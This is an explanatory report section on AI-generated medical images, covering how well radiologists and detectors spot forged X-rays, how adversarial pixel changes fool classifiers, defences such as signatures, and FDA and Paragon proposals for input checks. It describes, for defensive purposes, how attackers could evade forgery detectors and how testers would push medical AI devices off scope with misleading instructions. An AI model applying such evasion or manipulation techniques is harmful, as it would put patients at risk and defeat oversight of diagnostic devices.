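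### Telling synthetic images from real ones

Newer generators can produce a whole image from a written description. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists from six countries, who first assessed the quality of a set of X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had generated half of them. Only 7 of the 17 radiologists (41%) spontaneously identified AI-generated images, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

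Once the radiologists knew that some of the X-rays were synthetic, they correctly classified 75% of the 154 as real or synthetic, where guessing would give 50%. On another 110 chest X-rays, half of them from a specialised generator called RoentGen, they scored 70%. Years of experience made no difference. GPT-4o, the model that had made the ChatGPT images, classified 85% of that set correctly, and GPT-5, from the same company, 83%. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59% and 56%.

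The synthetic X-rays tended to look too perfect, with smooth bones, symmetrical lungs and uniform noise. Training radiologists to notice these signs may help for a while, but a newer generator may not produce them. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* found that gastroenterologists easily recognised images from a CycleGAN but struggled with those from a diffusion model. Their overall accuracy was 61.2%.

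Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested two newer general-purpose generators. Four radiologists judged 1,280 synthetic chest X-rays and 320 genuine ones, each supposed to show one of four diseases. The generator received only a description for half of the synthetic images, and a description plus a real X-ray of a healthy person for the rest.

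The table compares these results with two other studies. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a test of 182 radiologists on 20 synthetic and 10 real images of several types. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists judged synthetic and real MRI scans of pituitary tumours.

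| Images | Readers | Synthetic images recognised | Real images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays generated from text | 4 | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Chest X-rays generated from text and a real X-ray | 4 | 34.0% | 92.4% |
| Several types of scan | 182 | 75.0% | 83.4% |
| MRI of pituitary tumours | 2 | 19.3% | 83.3% |

The neuroradiologists labelled 19.3% of the synthetic images and 16.7% of the real ones as synthetic, so they could hardly tell the two apart. X-rays were the easiest type of scan to classify (91% correct) and CT the hardest (70%), although 30 images are too few to be sure of this order.

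The chest X-ray result matters most for fraud, because a person could start from their own normal X-ray and add a disease to it. Generated images made up 80% of that test, and 96% of the images that radiologists called synthetic were synthetic. If only 10 of 10,000 X-rays were synthetic, radiologists with the same error rates would wrongly flag about 760 real X-rays and correctly flag four or five synthetic ones.

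### How detectors of generated images work

Software can look for traces that a radiologist would miss. Developers usually train a classifier on genuine and generated images and design it to ignore anatomy as far as possible. One of the operations in the detector that Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CTForensics*, built for CT compares each pixel x₀ with its neighbours xᵢ:

y = Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − x₀)

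where the weights wᵢ come from training. In a uniform region every difference is zero, so smooth tissue disappears and small irregularities remain. The detector also analyses the image's frequencies, which describe how much of it consists of broad shapes and how much of fine texture. In genuine CT slices the strength falls off smoothly from broad to fine. Generated slices show streaks and uneven amounts of fine detail, in patterns that depend on the generator.

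A classifier learns whatever separates the genuine images in its training set from the generated ones, so it may miss images from a new generator that leaves different or fainter traces. *AI-GenBench* (2025) therefore proposes training detectors on images from older generators and testing them on images from ones released later, as happens in actual use.

Published results on unfamiliar generators vary widely. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) retrained seven existing detectors on images from twelve medical generators. The detectors' average accuracies ranged from 60.5% to 71.8%, even though the test images came from the same generators. The team's own detector averaged 91.6%, and 86.6% on retinal images from a generator it had not encountered. Three medical specialists scored between 68.5% and 74.1%.

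The CTForensics detector was trained on images from a single generator and averaged 96.0% across ten generators, nine of which were not used in its training. But all the genuine slices came from one public collection, and some of the forgeries were made from scans from elsewhere, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the public collection.

In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) studied a research archive that screens incoming chest X-rays. They trained a detector on genuine X-rays from the NIH and synthetic ones from one generator, and set its threshold to flag about 5% of genuine images. It flagged 110 of 2,297 genuine images and 4,677 of 5,000 images from a second generator that the detector had not trained on. Of the synthetic images, 152 passed both this check and an automatic check of image quality.

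The detector then met ordinary changes that had nothing to do with forgery:

- On 957 genuine X-rays from an Indiana University collection, it flagged 568, or 59%, as synthetic.
- After JPEG compression, which shrinks an image file by discarding fine detail, it flagged 820 of 1,000 genuine NIH images.
- Resetting the threshold for compressed images cut the false flags to 65, but the detector then caught only 486 of 1,000 synthetic images. The AUROC had fallen from 0.987 to 0.841, so no threshold could restore the original performance.

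A detector of generated images therefore also fails on unfamiliar inputs. *MedForge* (2026) presents another detector, which kept its accuracy above 89% on four unfamiliar collections of forgeries. When Shahriyar and colleagues ran it on 300 genuine NIH X-rays, it classified 178 as fake. Its developers designed it mainly to find local alterations, which may explain why it missed fully synthetic images but not why it classified genuine ones as fake.

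An anomaly detector that learns only from genuine scans would not need examples from each generator. In CTForensics, Li and colleagues mention a diffusion-based detector of this kind, but its developers had tested it on only two forgery methods, which is too little evidence to expect it to catch forgeries made by a new method.

### Changes too small to see

A forged nodule changes what the scan shows, whereas an adversarial change alters many pixels too slightly for a person to notice, in a pattern chosen to change a classifier's answer.

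A simple classifier shows why this is possible. Suppose that it computes the log-odds of disease as a weighted sum of pixel values, w · x + b. If an attacker moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the total, the log-odds rise by

ε × Σ|wᵢ|.

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If the weights average 0.01 in size and ε is 0.004, about one grey level out of 256, the log-odds rise by 2, enough to move the predicted chance of disease from 27% to 73%. Deep networks often behave roughly like weighted sums when the input changes this little.

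Referring a scan to a radiologist is a good defence here, because the radiologist still sees the true anatomy, but it works poorly against forged nodules, which misled all three radiologists.

But the check first has to flag the image. A detector that averages pixel differences would hardly respond, since no pixel has changed by more than 0.004. A detector that uses the classifier's internal features is more likely to flag it, because the attack must alter some of those features to change the answer. However, an attacker who knows the detector can look for a change that misleads the classifier while keeping the suspicion score low. Zhang and colleagues proved that almost any score fails to distinguish some unsuitable images from good ones, and an attacker has a reason to search for those images.

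Nobody designed the unsuitable images in the medical benchmarks to evade the detector, so a high AUROC on them is not evidence that the detector can resist an attack.

### Signatures, secure transfer and earlier scans

A digital signature makes a forged scan detectable, however realistic it looks. The scanner computes a short code, called a hash, from the image file and signs it with a secret key. The hospital's viewing software later recomputes the hash and uses a matching public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed even one pixel, the hashes differ and the check fails.

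Mirsky and colleagues consider digital signatures the best way to detect tampering. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supported them in 2019, and some suppliers offered the feature, but the researchers had not seen a hospital use it. They add that signatures help only if the hospital uses valid certificates and the viewing software checks them.

A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it, but not that the scanner was free of malicious software or that the scan belongs to the named patient. Routine compression or removal of the patient's name may change the file, so the hospital has to sign the new version and record what it changed.

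Encrypted transfer stops an intruder on the network from altering a scan between the scanner and the archive. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans in a working hospital during a covert security test and found that its imaging network did not use encryption. The supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encryption was "not common practice". That was in 2019, and hospitals may have improved since. Encryption in transit does not stop an insider from altering a scan in the archive.

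Watermarks hide a signal in the image that tampering would disturb. RSNA's release recommends them alongside signatures linked to the technologist who took the image. Watermarks can show where someone altered a scan, but they also add noise that could interfere with diagnosis.

Comparing a scan with the patient's earlier ones could expose a forgery if the bones or blood vessels do not match. In a study by Wang and colleagues, radiologists were shown synthetic X-rays that they had previously failed to spot, each next to a real one. They picked out the synthetic image 79% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This support is indirect because the real X-ray came from a different patient, and the radiologists also knew that one of the two was synthetic.

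Comparing against earlier scans would help least when a nodule has been added to the patient's own scan, because the rest of the anatomy matches and a real new cancer would also be missing from the earlier scans. A known tumour that vanishes without treatment should raise more suspicion. Some patients have no earlier scans, and an intruder with access to the archive could alter any that exist. Before a major operation, a second scan on another machine would be stronger evidence, but it would take time and, for CT, expose the patient to more radiation.

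For research archives, Shahriyar and colleagues propose recording where an image came from separately from how it looks. Their register records whether the claim that an image shows a real examination is verified, unsupported or unknown, along with the image's intended use. The same synthetic X-ray can then enter a training set openly labelled as synthetic but cannot pass as a patient's record. In a small trial, the register rejected every unsupported claim. Adding the image checks reduced the number of verified genuine X-rays accepted from four to two.

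The register depends on someone verifying the source and on other archives preserving the record. When the researchers removed the verification details and moved images to another archive, a permissive import program treated the images as trusted, while a stricter one that compared hashes left their status as unknown.

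## Proposals to put input checks into medical device rules

A hospital that buys an AI device can't easily build an input check for it, because many checks compare each patient with the device's training data, which manufacturers treat as a trade secret. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Paragon Health Institute, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme called Digital Similarity Analysis (DSA), in which manufacturers would let hospitals compare a patient's image with the training data without seeing that data. The institute, a US group that promotes market-based health policy and says it takes no money from industry, announced the proposal in May.

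In August, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, published a discussion paper on those that use generative AI. Neither document would require an input check.

### Comparing a patient with the training data

Paragon limits its proposal to devices that analyse medical images. DSA would work as follows.

1. The hospital sends the patient's image over a secure connection to the manufacturer, or to a company that runs DSA in a private cloud.
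2. Software compares the image with the device's training and test images and combines the results into a score.
3. If the image is an outlier, the software alerts the physician before the device runs.
4. The physician either does without the device, uses it but has its result validated separately, or uses it and treats its result with lower confidence.

Paragon prefers this to having an outside body certify the device, having a consultant assess its training data, or asking physicians to read the manufacturer's description of that data. It expects the first two to cost more than rural hospitals can afford. None of the three examines the individual patient's image. A training set can include many people of a patient's age, sex and ethnicity but no image like that patient's.

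Vandersluis and Savulescu, whom Paragon cites, suggested withholding a breast cancer algorithm from men because its training data came only from women. Paragon objects that a rule based on groups may deny a device to patients for whom it would work. This is a good argument for checking patients individually, provided that the check measures something relevant to the device's errors.

A physician who receives an outlier alert can discount the device's output or validate it separately, but either may be hard to do. If the device reports a 90% chance of cancer, the physician cannot tell from the alert whether to treat that as 80% or 40%. Separate validation may require a specialist, and a rural hospital may have wanted the device because it has too few specialists.

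### What the score would measure

Paragon proposes combining four comparisons but gives no formula. One way to write the score is

score = w₁A + w₂B + w₃C + w₄D,

where A is the image's similarity to the training set as a whole, B is the share of training images that closely resemble it, C is its similarity to the test set as a whole, and D is its similarity to the closest test image. Paragon wants C and D to count for more, because the manufacturer has measured the device's performance on the test images.

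Suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the software flags scores below 0.7. The similarities in this example are invented.

| Patient | A | B | C | D | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar disease, usual scanner | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 | Pass |
| Familiar disease, new scanner | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.53 | Flag |

The top-ranked detector in OpenMIBOOD had the same weakness with tissue images. It detected a new scanner far more reliably than an unfamiliar tumour. Paragon counts sensitivity to equipment as an advantage of DSA. This sensitivity helps if the new scanner makes the device less accurate, but otherwise it produces false flags.

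Like the density scores in Amsterdam, B puts patients from small groups at a disadvantage. It would be low for a condition shown in 1,000 of 100,000 training images, even though 1,000 examples could be plenty for the device to learn from. This makes it harder for DSA to make devices safer for under-represented groups, as Paragon hopes it will.

D has a different fault, which is that a close match between a patient's image and a test image would raise the score even if the device had misread the test image. The manufacturer knows which test images the device misread, so it could instead report the error rate on the 20 most similar ones, which would tell a physician more than similarity alone.

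Paragon expects developers to build DSA largely from existing image-comparison methods, which it says already work for recognising faces and finding duplicate pictures. But success at those tasks does not show that a method can predict a medical device's errors. For example, the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), one of the methods Paragon lists, recognises features at any size or rotation, so an upside-down X-ray could match the training images well even if the device would misread it.

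DSA would also not use the device's internal features, partly to protect trade secrets and partly so that one product could serve many devices. Without these features, a comparison may pick up differences that don't affect the device's output and miss ones that do. If the manufacturer runs the service itself, secrecy is no reason to leave the features out.

### Thresholds and missed cases

Paragon says that developers will have to find the thresholds by experiment, but it does not say who should choose them. Manufacturers would have an incentive to choose thresholds that keep alerts rare. Paragon expects them to offer DSA because it would make their devices seem less risky to buyers, but every alert also gives a customer a reason not to use the product.

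A proper test would compare the device's error rate on flagged and unflagged images. If it errs on 3% of unflagged images and 6% of flagged ones, researchers would need about 750 images of each kind, with known correct answers, to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If DSA flags 5% of images, they would have to collect about 15,000 to obtain 750 flagged ones, and repeat the work for each device.

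Paragon suggests a pilot in the US Veterans Health Administration, which has 1,380 facilities and serves more than 9.1 million people. A system that large could supply enough images, although experts would still have to determine the correct answers. The pilot should also count false alerts, since only about one in five flags was correct when MD Anderson checked its liver outlines.

Paragon acknowledges that an outlier alert doesn't predict an error, but doesn't say who would be responsible if DSA passed an image and the device then missed a tumour. The physician may have relied on the lack of an alert, the manufacturer may have set the threshold, and another company may have run the comparison. The hospital would need, at least, a record of the score, the threshold, the software version and the physician's decision.

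Paragon also claims that DSA needs no FDA approval, because it judges whether a device is suitable and does not provide the medical function itself. This is questionable because the definition of a medical device that Paragon quotes can cover products for use in diagnosing disease, and DSA would analyse a patient's scan and could lead a physician to disregard a diagnosis.

### Why FDA is reconsidering how it tests devices

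FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is open for comment until October 19, 2026. FDA says the discussion paper is not draft or final guidance, and the paper leaves open whether its ideas would require new legal powers.

The FDA has usually relied on tests with a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs. For generative devices, their range "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to the paper as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). This applies especially to language models, which have no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

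One solution is to restrict what the device can do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies apply for authorisation, mentions UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. MedTech Dive, which reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, may not count such a restricted design.

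DSA would be of little use for many language-model devices, even if someone adapted it to text, because their manufacturers often build on another company's model and do not have its training data. FDA's paper raises the possibility of a confidential file in which the model's developer would describe the training data and promise to give notice of updates. The file would help FDA assess a device, but it would not let anyone compare a patient's question with the training text.

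### Examining a device like a doctor

FDA is considering an evaluation modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The first stage, benchmarking, would test the device's clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and performance across different patients. In the second, clinical confirmation, the manufacturer would show that the device works under realistic conditions. The manufacturer might run it on past cases, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers, or conduct a prospective trial.

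Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks might cover. Two of them come close to an input check:

- **Staying within scope.** Testers would try to draw the device away from its intended use with misleading instructions, emotional pressure or a long conversation that gradually changes subject. Refusing too often would also count as a failure.
- **Recognising uncertainty.** The device should defer to a clinician when it is unsure, and false confidence about disputed or outdated information would count as a safety failure.

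FDA would evaluate the device as users receive it, so testers would assess any built-in check together with the model. Suppose a model gets 80 of 1,000 test questions wrong, and a check withholds 100 answers, 40 of them wrong. The remaining 900 answers contain 40 errors, so the error rate falls from 8% to 4.4%. The check also withholds 60 correct answers, so the evaluation has to penalise excessive refusals. Otherwise a manufacturer could lower the device's error rate by having it refuse every difficult question.

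A device can score well overall and still fail on unusual patients. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA might compare a device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. On a hypothetical exam with 990 ordinary cases and 10 unusual ones, a device that gets 940 of the ordinary cases right and none of the unusual ones would score 94%. A clinician who gets 911 ordinary cases and 6 unusual ones right would score about 92%. The device would score higher despite failing all 10 unusual cases, where an input check would matter most.

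The FDA proposes testing performance in subgroups, which would expose such failures if the testers knew which subgroups to include. Testoni and Calixto's results on speech and language pathology suggest that testers may not know. The analogy with doctors is weakest here, because a medical student who does well in ten subjects is unlikely to score close to chance in the eleventh.

Shadow deployment is a form of clinical confirmation that would suit input checks particularly well. The device runs on real patients' data, but clinicians do not see its output. A manufacturer could record every flag, have experts review both flagged and unflagged cases, and work out how many flags were right before any of them interrupted a clinician.

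Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that FDA does not explain how manufacturers should set the requirements that determine a passing mark. She thinks this question should come before the choice of tests. It also applies to input checks, because a manufacturer can't decide how many unsuitable questions a check must catch before specifying what the device is for.

### Monitoring after release

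FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three forms this monitoring could take: repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for a decline in performance after changes in the patients, the data or the model.

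Monitoring for changes in the patients resembles OOD detection, but it looks for shifts in a population, whereas DSA looks for unusual individuals. Suppose that software averages a suspicion score over 1,000 patients. If a new scanner raises every score by a fifth of a standard deviation, the average rises by more than six times its usual random error. This change is easy to detect in the average but hard to detect by checking patients individually. If instead one patient's score is five standard deviations too high, a check on individuals would flag that patient at once, but the average would move by only about a sixth of its random error.

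Reviewing a sample of answers has similar limits. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, clinicians who read 500 randomly chosen answers have a 39% chance of seeing at least one. This kind of monitoring can reveal common problems, but it does not protect the patients affected before anyone notices.

Innolitics supports less testing before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one population, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. It also sells help with this kind of work, and acknowledges that less testing before release would save manufacturers money. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed some evidence to come after authorisation, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

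Updates to the underlying model are another problem, because its developer may make them without involving the device manufacturer. National Law Review advises manufacturers to require timely notice of updates in their contracts. An input check would need retesting after such an update, just as the threshold for the liver outlines might stop working with a new version. The FDA already lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes so that some of them do not need a new application. A manufacturer could include recalibrating the input check in that plan.

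### Evidence of performance instead of a detector

None of the FDA's proposals would require a separate OOD detector. Manufacturers would have to show that the finished device behaves safely, and they could do this with a detector, a restricted set of inputs or a model that declines unsuitable questions. That flexibility makes sense because the best detector varies widely from task to task. If a rule required a detector without specifying its performance, a manufacturer could comply by using one that misses unfamiliar diseases.

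For conventional devices, much of the protection comes from testing and labelling. Innolitics reproduces the special controls, or conditions of authorisation, for a radiology device. They include performance tests with results broken down by patient group and type of equipment, and a label that describes the intended patients and users. The physician must then notice when a patient does not fit the label. Paragon doubts that physicians would consult a description of the training data for every patient, given how often they neglect drug labels. An automatic check could at least compare each patient's age and type of scan with the label.

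FDA also offers developers a tool called DRAGen for studying classifiers before release. According to FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, DRAGen creates virtual samples from existing images and runs a classifier on them to identify the kinds of error it might make on new populations. This could help a manufacturer decide which groups to test or exclude. DRAGen does not check individual patients after release, and it can explore only variations that it can build from the images it receives.

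### Three devices out of 1,357

Lunde (2026) reviewed all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025, and looked for linked trials and publications.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of patient-centred outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

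Manufacturers may still have tested the other devices. Paragon cites Windecker's 2025 study of 903 devices, which found reports of clinical performance studies for about half of them. For a quarter, it found explicit statements that no such study had been done. A performance study can show that a device reads old scans accurately without showing that patients benefit, so the two sets of findings are compatible. Lunde's search would also miss any trial that had no public link to the device.

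The way most devices reach the market helps explain the gap. AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that most used the 510(k) pathway, which does not require clinical studies. Instead, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* adds that industry led 32 of the 34 trials. Radiology accounted for 78% of the devices, but only 1% of those were linked to a prospective trial.

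Poor evidence about the devices makes input checks harder to validate. To find out whether a device's results are worse for flagged patients, researchers need to know which results were wrong, which often takes months of follow-up. In another study that Paragon cites, Lee and colleagues linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Recalls can reveal faults that affect many patients, but they are a poor way to find occasional errors on unusual patients.

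Lunde also warns that FDA clearance often opens the way for sales in low- and middle-income countries, where hospitals may start using a device without local validation. Their patients and scanners may differ considerably from those in the training data. TechTarget reports that the review recommends registering prospective trials before clearance and testing devices in the populations that will use them. If those trials also recorded a similarity score for every patient, researchers could test a scheme such as DSA where unfamiliar patients are most common, without a separate study.
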